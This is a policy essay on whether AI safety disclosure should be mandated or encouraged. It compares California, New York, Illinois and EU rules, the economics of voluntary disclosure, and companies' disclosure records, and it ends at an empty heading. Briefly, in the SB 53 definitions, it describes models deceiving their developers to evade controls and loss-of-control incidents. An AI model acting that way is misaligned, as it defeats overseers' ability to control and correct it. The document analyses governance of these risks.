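# When AI safety disclosure should be mandated rather than encouraged

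## What AI safety disclosure is and who must now make it

AI safety disclosure is the release of information about an AI model's dangers by the company that built it. This can include what the model can do, how the company tested it, which safeguards surround it, and what has gone wrong since release. The company can publish the information or give it privately to a government, a customer or an outside expert. For years developers chose what to reveal. The European Union has imposed binding rules since August 2025 and California since January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois start to apply in January 2027. Lawmakers are still arguing over which facts developers should have to reveal, which ones they will reveal if they benefit from doing so, and who should receive them.

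*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which could find thousands of security flaws in the major operating systems on its own. A developer learns a fact like this from its own tests, usually before any outsider can. The firms that maintain the operating systems could fix the flaws if someone gave them the details, though a criminal could also do a great deal with those details. A hospital's IT department could not fix the flaws but could install updates faster, and a government could prepare for attacks or ask for a delay. Someone choosing between two chatbots could do very little with the fact.

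### Tests, documents and incidents

Developers get most of this knowledge from safety evaluations, which test whether a model can do dangerous things or tends to do them. An evaluator might ask a model for help with the steps of making a pathogen and have biologists grade the answers, or tell it to break into a practice network and see whether it succeeds.

A developer's safety framework, its published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks, determines how it responds to an alarming test result. A framework typically sets capability thresholds, and if a model reaches one, the company adds specified safeguards before release. The developer reports the test results, along with the model's risks and safeguards, in a system card published with the model. Readers can compare the card with the framework to check whether the company did what it promised.

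Reports of critical safety incidents come later, when something has already happened. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, uses that term for four kinds of event:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that kills or injures someone
- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its outputs) that leads to death or injury
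- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The definition of "critical safety incident" is narrower than the phrase suggests. Stealing a frontier model's weights does not count if the theft has not yet hurt anyone.

"Catastrophic risk" is narrow too. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade its developer's or user's control. The cyberattack clause would therefore seem not to cover a model with Mythos's skills if a hacker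 directed its every step.

### From exhortation to mandate

A government that wants developers to disclose such facts has several tools, the strongest of which is a legal duty. The weakest is urging developers to disclose, whether through officials or a statute. Under SB 53, for example, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match or exceed the industry's best practice in their reports. A public pledge, such as the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments that twenty AI companies signed in May 2024, is slightly stronger because a company that breaks it risks embarrassment. A government or standards body can also write a standard format for voluntary disclosure, so that firms that disclose answer the same questions and readers can compare them, but firms can still choose not to disclose.

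Under a purchasing condition, a government department or other large customer buys only from developers that disclose. A safe harbour gives developers legal protection in return for disclosure. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February 2026, would shield a developer from liability for critical harms it had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. That is a lot of protection for publishing two documents, and whether the arrangement is good for everyone else depends on what the documents must contain.

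A penalty default is a legal rule that the developer would not want and can escape by producing information. A regulator might, for instance, bar every new model from hospitals until its developer hands over test results. A mandate goes further by imposing a legal duty to reveal specified information, with no way to opt out. Pledges, standard formats, purchasing conditions and safe harbours all count as encouraged disclosure because the developer may refuse. The developer may also refuse to disclose under a penalty default, but the unwanted rule then continues to apply.

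### Revealing, finding out and acting

People who argue about disclosure often confuse three separate duties: to reveal what one knows, to find out, and to act safely. A developer that never tests whether its model helps with bioweapons can satisfy a bare duty to reveal by truthfully reporting that it has no results. Another developer might run the test, get a frightening result, publish it and release the model unchanged. That developer has fulfilled the first two duties, but nobody is safer unless someone who reads the report acts on it.

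SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. A large developer must summarise the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under its own framework, along with the results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reads the matching clause in the Illinois law as making the assessments compulsory, since a company cannot report the outcome of a test it never ran. That seems right, but the developer writes the framework that determines which tests there are.

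The duty to act arises indirectly, because a developer must comply with its published framework or face a fine. A promise to add safeguards therefore becomes legally binding once published, but a company that promises less has less to comply with. California's legislators acknowledged this limit in the bill's findings, writing that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. According to CSIS, none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York revived the shutdown requirement, and across the states the most demanding proposals failed while those that mirrored what companies already did became law.

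### Which companies the laws cover

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds. The EU's computing threshold is a tenth as high, at 10²⁵ operations, and the European AI Office, which enforces the rules, can exempt a model above the threshold or add one below it.

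METR names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the developers that these laws govern, so the claim in some older commentary that no existing model meets the American threshold is out of date. California also counts computing power used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the original training run, so a model can cross the threshold well after that run ends.

Smaller frontier developers must also publish a basic report with each model, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

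### California, New York and Illinois

California requires a large developer to publish a safety framework covering ten topics, including its risk thresholds, its use of outside assessors, the security of its weights and the risks of using its own models internally. The developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. With each new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card containing this information meets the reporting requirement.

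The other two duties require reporting to the state. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A large developer must also send the Office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. Developers use powerful models for their own research and coding before releasing them, and a model that is never released does not require a transparency report. The public does not see these summaries or the incident reports, but from January 2027 the Office must publish an anonymised yearly digest of incidents.

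Only the attorney general can sue, and the state can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company large enough to face the penalty. According to a California Legislature analysis of the late amendments, the maximum had been $10 million, and companies would have had to publish risk assessments for internal models until legislators made those assessments confidential. CSIS reports that in July 2025 legislators also added a requirement to hire an outside evaluator, then removed it before the final text.

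The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows the same template but sets a shorter reporting deadline. From January 2027, a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. California's reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, which leaves more room to investigate before the period begins. The New York act also requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to run the scheme, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million after a first violation. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement identifying itself and its owners. Unlike California's law, the act has no whistleblower protections.

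In July 2026 Illinois became the third state to legislate, with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The act has the 72-hour deadline and, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the same $1 million and $3 million penalties as New York. Its new requirement is an annual audit. From January 2028 each large developer must hire an independent third party to check its compliance with the framework and reporting rules. The auditor needs expertise in frontier model safety, can have no financial interest in the developer, and cannot take a fee that depends on the findings. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. METR points out that the auditor checks whether the company followed its framework, but is not instructed to judge whether the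 models are safe.

Lawyers disagree about how well the three laws fit together. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork, while *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes a common state-level model. On frontier safety, the common model seems closer to the texts. The definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident match almost word for word, and a developer that met the New York deadline and the Illinois audit rule would cover most of the differences.

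### The European Union

The EU's AI Act goes beyond disclosure. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and to track and report incidents. A Code of Practice explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta declined, so it must show in other ways that it complies. The AI Office has had the power to enforce the rules since August 2026.

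A signatory must give the AI Office its framework and, before putting a model on the European market, a report explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable. It must publish summaries of these only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks, so the regulator may learn much more than the public. The Code also asks for outside evaluators on each new model, unless the model is similar to, or safer than, one already assessed. The risks it covers include harmful manipulation and cyber offence generally, without the American condition that the model act alone. Its incident rules also cover thefts of model weights that SB 53 leaves out. A developer must report a serious security breach within five days, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

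| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 | August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵, adjustable |
| Public documents | Framework, report with each model | Same, in more detail | Same, plus audit summary and redacted audit report | Summaries, where needed |
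| Documents for government | Internal-use risk summaries | Internal-use risk summaries, ownership statement | Internal-use risk summaries, disclosure statement | Framework, full report on each model |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm |
| Outside check | Developer states how far outsiders took part | Same | Annual audit of procedure | Outside evaluators for most new models |

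### Federal proposals

Congress has passed no equivalent, and much of the federal effort has gone into stopping state AI laws. In the summer of 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on such laws (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). That December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge them in court. After Mythos, the White House considered making developers submit their most capable models for review before release, but the order it issued in June 2026 only set up a way for them to volunteer. Members of Congress have meanwhile borrowed from the state laws while trying to displace them. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft that would suspend state laws on model development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER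 Act, which would set uniform national rules for transparency, audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A Senate draft from September goes beyond disclosure. It would place a duty of care on AI firms and let the government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). California and New York can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting in place of their own. Illinois can do so for its whole act, but only if the federal rule also requires independent audits.

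## When firms disclose without being told to

Economic theory gives some reason to doubt the assumption behind mandated disclosure, that developers would otherwise keep too much to themselves. If lying is illegal and disclosure is cheap, a firm with a good product wants buyers to know about it. Once the good firms have disclosed, buyers can guess that the firms still silent have worse products.

Two economists worked this out independently. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a monopolist selling boxes of apples. A box holds anything from zero to 100 apples, and only the seller knows how many. The seller cannot lie on the label but can be as vague as he likes. If a label promises at least six apples, a sensible customer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven.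 By the same logic, the customer concludes that an unlabelled box is empty. A seller who expects customers to reason this way prints the true number. Grossman chose a monopolist whom customers deal with only once because such a seller has the most to gain from misleading them. Even then, customers can work out what the seller's silence means without any experience of the firm.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with a salesman who knows several facts about a product and can conceal but not misstate them. The buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that whatever the salesman withholds is very unfavourable. The salesman's best response is to reveal everything.

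Grossman distinguished laws against lying from laws that require firms to disclose particular facts. His argument implies that when disclosure is free, laws against lying make disclosure requirements unnecessary. California's SB 53 contains both kinds of rule. If Grossman's conditions held for frontier AI, the state could have banned misleading statements without also listing what developers must publish.

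### Five developers

Suppose five developers have safety grades of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Buyers know this but cannot tell which developer has which grade, so they pay a price equal to the grade they expect. If nobody discloses, every model sells for 3. The grade 5 developer can get 5 by proving its grade, so it does. The average grade of the silent developers then drops to 2.5, and the grade 4 developer would earn more by disclosing too.

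| Developers still silent | Price of a silent model | Next to consider disclosing | Earnings if disclosure is free | Earnings if disclosure costs 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades 1 to 5 | 3 | Grade 5 | 5 | 4.2 |
| Grades 1 to 4 | 2.5 | Grade 4 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Grades 1 to 3 | 2 | Grade 3 | 3 | 2.2 |
| Grades 1 and 2 | 1.5 | Grade 2 | 2 | 1.2 |

When disclosure is free, each developer in turn gains by disclosing, until only the grade 1 developer stays silent. That developer earns 1 whether it discloses or not, and buyers can work out its grade from its silence. Economists call this process unraveling.

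With a disclosure cost of 0.8, unraveling stops early. The firms with grades 5, 4 and 3 still disclose, but the grade 2 firm would earn 1.2 by disclosing and 1.5 by staying silent alongside the grade 1 firm. Both stay silent, and buyers cannot tell them apart.

A grade 2 developer's decision also depends on what buyers believe. If buyers had assumed from the start that any silent developer was grade 1, staying silent would earn only 1, and a grade 2 developer would pay to disclose. It would disclose whatever buyers believed if the cost were below 0.5, and stay silent if the cost were above 1.

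### How well frontier AI fits the theory

Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, reviewed the research and listed eight assumptions behind full unraveling:

- products differ along a single, well-defined dimension of quality
- sellers know their own quality completely, and nobody else does
- disclosure costs nothing
- there is one seller, or there are competitors who do not plan around each other's moves
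- buyers will pay something for any improvement
- buyers all want the same thing
- buyers draw rational conclusions about products whose sellers stay silent
- everyone knows how quality is spread across the market

AI safety can't be measured with a single number, the way apples in a box can be counted. A model may reliably refuse questions about pathogens and still be very useful to a hacker. Some buyers also want the dangerous skill. A security company might pay extra for a model that finds software flaws as well as Mythos does, while a school would prefer a model without that skill. In *Private disclosure*, de Meza (1984) found that even an honest monopolist may reveal too little when buyers disagree about which product is better.

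Competition can also discourage good firms from disclosing. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) models two rivals whose products differ in quality and in some matter of taste. If a firm proves that its product is good, buyers may start to see the two products as closer substitutes and choose on price, so both firms' profits fall. With certain mixes of buyers, a firm with an excellent product therefore prefers to say nothing, even when disclosure is free. Hotz and Xiao wanted to explain why industries fight disclosure laws that, according to the theory, only their worst members should fear. American car dealers lobbied successfully in 1976 against federal inspection and disclosure rules for used cars, and the restaurant trade opposed public hygiene grades in Los Angeles in 1998. Frontier AI also has a handful of large firms selling similar assistants, so they might plausibly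 stay silent for the same reason.

A whole industry may also stay quiet because a firm that claims its product is safer draws customers' attention to the danger. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers, who were all reluctant to discuss long-term harm even though some brands were less harmful than others. Similarly, a developer that advertised its model as half as likely as a rival's to help with a bioweapon would also inform many customers that models can help with bioweapons.

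Developers know more about their models than anyone else does, but they don't know everything, and some may prefer not to find out. This weakens unraveling more than one might expect. If disclosure is free again and each of the five developers has an even chance of having no test results, buyers cannot tell whether a silent developer has bad results or none. The silent group now includes some good models that nobody has tested, so its average grade is about 2.6. A developer that knows its grade is 1 or 2 can therefore stay silent indefinitely and pass for an untested one. Milgrom recognized this difficulty, and in his main model the buyer must be able to verify the claim "I have reported everything I know."

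He also considered a buyer who can absorb only some of the facts, in which case the salesman reports the most favourable ones. Someone skimming a long system card seems to be such a buyer.

Publishing a test result takes a developer little staff time, but the other drawbacks can be much larger. Participants in the workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) worried that detailed disclosures could help people misuse models, and that without legal protection developers would have strong reasons to suppress information. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) adds trade secrets to these concerns. Disclosure also sets a precedent. If a developer published a reassuring result from a bioweapons test this year, it would have to explain leaving the test out of next year's system card, so it may decide never to publish one.

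Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, found that firms disclose less good news when they risk lawsuits for hiding bad news. If the law punishes firms for hiding problems, investors take silence as a mildly good sign, so a firm with good news has less reason to announce it. Marinovic and Varas nevertheless argue that stricter law may be an efficient way to draw out information, particularly when it is commercially sensitive.

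Verification is even harder. Grossman contrasted a seller's count of apples, which a customer can check, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world, which a patient has no practical way to check. A developer's claim that its model gives no meaningful help with a bioweapon is closer to the doctor's, because checking it might take biologists, weeks of work and access to a version of the model without safeguards. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) accepts that developers may publish selectively, and suggests third-party audits among other remedies.

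Grossman thought that warranties could show buyers a product's quality when direct proof was too expensive. A lawyer who charges $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss shows confidence in a way any client can understand. An AI developer could likewise promise to compensate customers for a data breach. But warranties would not work for the catastrophes that SB 53 covers, because few companies could pay for the worst of them and most of the victims would not be customers with a warranty.

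Whether buyers care depends on the risk. They have good reason to pay for a model that keeps their files secure, but much less reason to pay for one that refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen. Policymakers are also an audience for disclosure. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that developers who disclose how they use models internally can earn trust and reassure policymakers. A government can reward disclosure with contracts or lighter regulation. Unraveling might work better with officials than with customers, because officials have to worry about catastrophes and can press a silent company for answers.

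### What people infer from silence

Even if everything else were in place, buyers would still have to treat silence as bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested whether people do this with money at stake. In a laboratory at Harvard Business School, 324 people played 45 rounds of a game. In each round, a computer paired players anonymously as sender and receiver and drew a secret number from 1 to 5, all equally likely. The sender saw the number and either reported it truthfully or skipped the report. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for higher guesses, whatever the true number. In theory, senders should report every number from 2 to 5, and a receiver who gets no report should guess 1.

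Senders reported about 95% of 4s and 5s and 81% of 3s, but only 44% of 2s and 11% of 1s. Hiding a 2 was the right decision, because receivers who had no feedback guessed about 2.3 on average after a silence, when the true average was about 1.8. When asked afterwards, these receivers thought senders had reported roughly 27% of 2s. The real figure was 42%, so they overestimated how many silences hid a 2. Senders had a much better idea of what receivers would do, and many players who were shrewd about hiding low numbers as senders were too trusting as receivers.

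The researchers varied how much players could learn. Without any feedback, 114 people played a fixed role and another 120 switched roles at random. The remaining 90 switched roles and, after every round, saw the secret number, the sender's choice, the guess and their own earnings. Only this last group played close to what the theory predicts. In the final 15 rounds, its receivers guessed 1.50 when the sender stayed silent, against a true average of 1.46. Its senders were slower to adjust and still hid a third of 2s in the last five rounds.

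None of the other changes the researchers tried worked. Switching roles made little difference by itself, and when the stakes were raised tenfold for the fixed-role players, receivers lost about as large a share of their possible earnings as before. The researchers also showed players how often senders in their session had reported each number, then had them play five more rounds. Among those who had gone without feedback, the average guess when the sender stayed silent went from 2.13 to 2.17. This result is discouraging because an earlier VoxEU summary of the research had recommended this kind of statistic as a realistic remedy.

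Most of the players were undergraduates, and a hospital's purchasing department or an insurer might well be more suspicious. But the game was far easier than buying an AI model, because it involved one number, no jargon, and a sender who definitely knew the answer.

Some evidence also comes from AI products. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, asked 330 people to make 30 judgements, such as whether a hotel review was fake, and let them delegate each one to any of ten simulated AI systems, some of which were bad. Without quality labels, people learned little about how many systems were bad, even though they found out after each judgement whether it was correct. An accuracy score helped them considerably, although some of the bad systems had high scores. When people could see everything relevant, they avoided the bad systems but still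 delegated only 58% of judgements to systems that were right 90% of the time. The researchers chose the labels, so the experiment did not test how people interpret a seller's silence. The results do suggest that feedback teaches people less when the products on offer keep changing, as they did here.

Buyers get almost no feedback about the risk of rare catastrophes. Suppose a customer thinks a supplier's model is equally likely to have a 1% or a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. After ten years without one, the customer should still think there is a 48% chance that the model has the higher risk. Developers replace their models long before then, and if a catastrophe does happen, customers learn about the risk too late to avoid the harm.

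Smaller signs of trouble appear sooner, when outsiders get around a model's safeguards, evaluators rerun tests, or thieves or careless users cause smaller incidents. But customers have to be able to connect these signs to the supplier that kept quiet. Readers of California's anonymised digest may learn how often things go wrong across the industry, but not whose models were involved. This is rather like the statistic that Jin and colleagues showed their players, which did not make them more suspicious.

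### When silence does no harm

A government does not have to mandate disclosure every time firms stay silent. *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (Jovanovic, 1982) concluded that firms voluntarily disclose more than is good for society, and that the best policy would be to subsidise sales made without disclosure.

The five developers show how this can be true. If nobody discloses, their models sell for 3 each, or 15 in total. If disclosure costs 0.8 and grades 3, 4 and 5 disclose, the prices are 5, 4, 3, 1.5 and 1.5, so buyers still pay 15 for the same five models. Disclosure has moved money from the worse developers to the better ones, at a total cost of 2.4 to those that disclosed. A mandate would raise that cost to 4 by making grades 1 and 2 disclose as well, and buyers as a group would be no better off.

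This works because the information does not change what anybody buys. *A More General Framework to Analyze Whether Voluntary Disclosure is Insufficient* (Celik, 2014) lets the buyer purchase more of a product when it seems better and less when it seems worse. Voluntary disclosure is still excessive if every level of quality is worth having and all are equally likely. But there can be too little of it if some products are so bad that the buyer would want none of them, or if the buyer expects bad products to be especially common. In both cases, a firm's silence can put buyers off a product that would have been useful to them. For example, a hospital that distrusts every developer that doesn't disclose may go without a model that would have helped its patients.

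Grossman and Celik both take quality as fixed, so disclosure in their models cannot push a firm to make a safer product. The sums above also count only the effects on buyers and sellers, which is a large omission when the danger is a pandemic. Jovanovic warned that his results seemed to depend on special features of his model, especially the assumption that firms cannot misrepresent their products.

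Still, the argument has force where the burden or risk of disclosure is the only reason for silence, and readers can sometimes tell whether this is so. A developer can state in one sentence whether it ran a particular test, without helping criminals. Burden and risk are poor excuses for leaving out that sentence, though they make it much easier to justify leaving out the full protocol of a pathogen test.

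### Cheaper checks and coarser grades

When cost is the problem, a government can reduce it instead of mandating disclosure. If disclosure cost the five developers 0.4 instead of 0.8, the developer at grade 2 would disclose voluntarily. Governments could fund evaluators or agree on standard tests, and a safe harbour would lower the legal risk. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes graduated levels of disclosure, one of which lets researchers share sensitive material with vetted outsiders who can check the work without publishing it. Lowering the cost may not be enough, however. Some cities send restaurants a hygiene scorecard ready to put on the door, and Jin and colleagues report that most restaurants do not post their grades unless they have to.

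A certifier can also attract more firms by publishing less about each of them. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2014) argue in *Coarse Grades* that this is why many certifiers measure quality precisely but announce only a pass. A mediocre firm won't pay for a certificate that reveals its mediocrity, but may pay for one that puts it in the same category as better firms.

To adapt one of their examples to AI, suppose developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and certification costs as much as buyers would pay for 40 extra points. If the certifier publishes exact scores, only developers above 80 apply. A developer at exactly 80 gains nothing by applying, because its score minus the 40-point cost is 40, the average score of the uncertified group. Developers with lower scores do better by staying out. Buyers therefore know only that each uncertified developer, a group that makes up four-fifths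 of the market, scores 80 or lower.

Now suppose the certifier publishes only whether a developer scored above 50. Those who pass average 75 and those who don't average 25. The difference of 50 exceeds the cost of 40, so every developer above 50 applies. Buyers know less about the best developers but more about the middling ones, and their average squared error falls from about 427 to 208. The error falls further, to about 107, if the certifier gives a plain pass to scores between 40 and 80 and publishes exact scores above 80.

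In this example, pass/fail grades improve on exact scores only when certification costs more than about 31 points, because when certification is cheap, most firms will accept an exact score anyway. The honours scheme does better than exact scores at any cost up to 50 points. Above that, no firm applies under any of these schemes.

In practice, voluntary labels tend to give less detail than mandatory ones. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found that only five of 174 voluntary environmental labels in OECD countries gave exact or finely divided grades, while all five mandatory labels did. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance met a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives its energy use. The comparison is rough, since governments may be more likely to mandate labels for things that are easy to measure.

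Evaluators can test a released model through ordinary access without the developer's cooperation, so they can publish exact scores. A pass-or-fail result would be more useful when they need the developer's permission, as with an unreleased model or the security of its weights. But Harbaugh and Rasmusen assume that a certifier can combine everything into a single score, and they specifically exclude cases such as hazardous chemicals, where one bad result is enough to fail a product. Dangerous AI capabilities look more like the chemicals, because good results on other tests don't make a model safe if it helps someone make a pathogen. A bare pass would also hide how close the model came to failing.

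## What AI developers have disclosed voluntarily

Until August 2025, neither American nor European law required AI developers to publish system cards or safety frameworks, so the years before then are a rough test of whether unraveling works. Nearly all developers published results on what their models could do, but far fewer published results on the dangers. If unraveling had worked, nearly every developer with reassuring safety results would have published them, and only those with the worst results would have stayed silent.

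### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to attack their own models to find flaws (red-teaming), protect model weights from theft, reward outsiders who reported problems, and publish safety reports on major new models. The White House set no penalty for breaking a promise and no procedure for checking compliance.

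In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether companies had kept their commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. For example, the commitment on weight security became three indicators: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Many of the disagreements came from vague wording in the commitments.

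The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large developers, had the six highest scores.

Companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The average for rewarding outsiders who report problems was 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, because they had agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. The best result, 92% for labelling AI-generated audio and images, is inflated because companies that made neither got full marks.

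A score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, so a company could guard its model weights well, say nothing about it and score zero. But the researchers were sometimes generous. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. So the 53% is best read as the share of promises for which companies had published some evidence.

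Wang and colleagues recommend that, six months after making a pledge, companies report on what they have done. Three years after companies made their first promises to the White House, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) still called for ways to check whether safety commitments are carried out.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores what companies disclose, whether or not they promised to disclose it. A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which other products can be built. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources that went into the model, such as data, labour and energy, 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 cover how people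 use it and how the company responds to problems.

The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The companies disclosed least about their training data. They earned an average of 15% of the points for disclosing its size, languages, subject matter and availability to outsiders, and eight companies earned none. They earned about a quarter of the points on computing power and on how much people use their models. Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, revealed how much computing their final training run had used. Copyright lawsuits give companies a reason to keep quiet about data, and they have continued to do so. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable models with downloadable weights came with a full account of its training data.

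No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its model. Overlap can inflate a model's score, because the model may have been trained on the answers.

Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their model's capabilities. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested their model's risks before release and published the results when it came out, and three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. This roughly fits the theory for a market where buyers care a lot about capability and less about danger. Wan and colleagues add that disclosing risks could expose a company to lawsuits.

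The researchers rewrote the test for 2025, so the sharp fall in the average score, which had risen from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, is weak evidence that companies disclosed less. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and several others became stricter. Participation gives clearer evidence of decline. In 2024 the researchers approached 19 companies and 14 submitted reports. In 2025 they approached 23 and only seven did. One company that declined said its team was too busy. Another said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers all do. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously shared. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

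The Index found more disclosure about weight security than the White House study did. Eight of the 13 companies described their measures, some for the first time because the researchers asked. This suggests that at least some of the earlier silence had little to do with the danger of disclosure. Google and Anthropic were among the eight, although both cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

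### Late, thin and missing system cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a system card, though it called the model its most capable yet. The company labelled the model "experimental", then gave it to all free users of the Gemini app within days (9to5Google, *Google is surprisingly rolling out Gemini 2.5 Pro (exp) to free users*). Asked about the card, a spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

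Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after the model's launch. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quote Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, who called the card "meager" and said it lacked key results, such as those from red-teaming. Bankston thought Google had either not finished its tests or decided to hold back the results until the model's full release. Google denied breaking any commitment and said it would publish a fuller report when the model left preview, with one such report per model family. In August 2025, sixty British lawmakers accused the company of a breach of trust, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

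OpenAI had published the safety report for Deep Research weeks late. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 and said it would not publish a report, because the model was "not a frontier model" and OpenAI's reasoning models beat it on many tests. Yet OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. Safety tests had found some of GPT-4o's risks to be below the company's danger threshold, and without a report, outsiders could not tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed it. Meta published a model card for Llama 4 that month, but critics found that it had about as little detail as Google's.

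xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no card at all and did not answer questions about whether one existed, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities but gave no results. xAI has since published cards for other models, including xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), which came out after California's law took effect.

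Google and OpenAI based their explanations on what kind of release each model was, rather than arguing that publication would help criminals or give away trade secrets. The pledges made this easy. The White House commitment on reports covered major public releases more powerful than the current state of the art, so a company could argue that a preview was not a full release or that its second-best model did not count. The Seoul commitments allow a company to withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. These terms are so open to interpretation that it is hard to prove a company broke its promise even when a card is missing.

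### The Seoul frameworks

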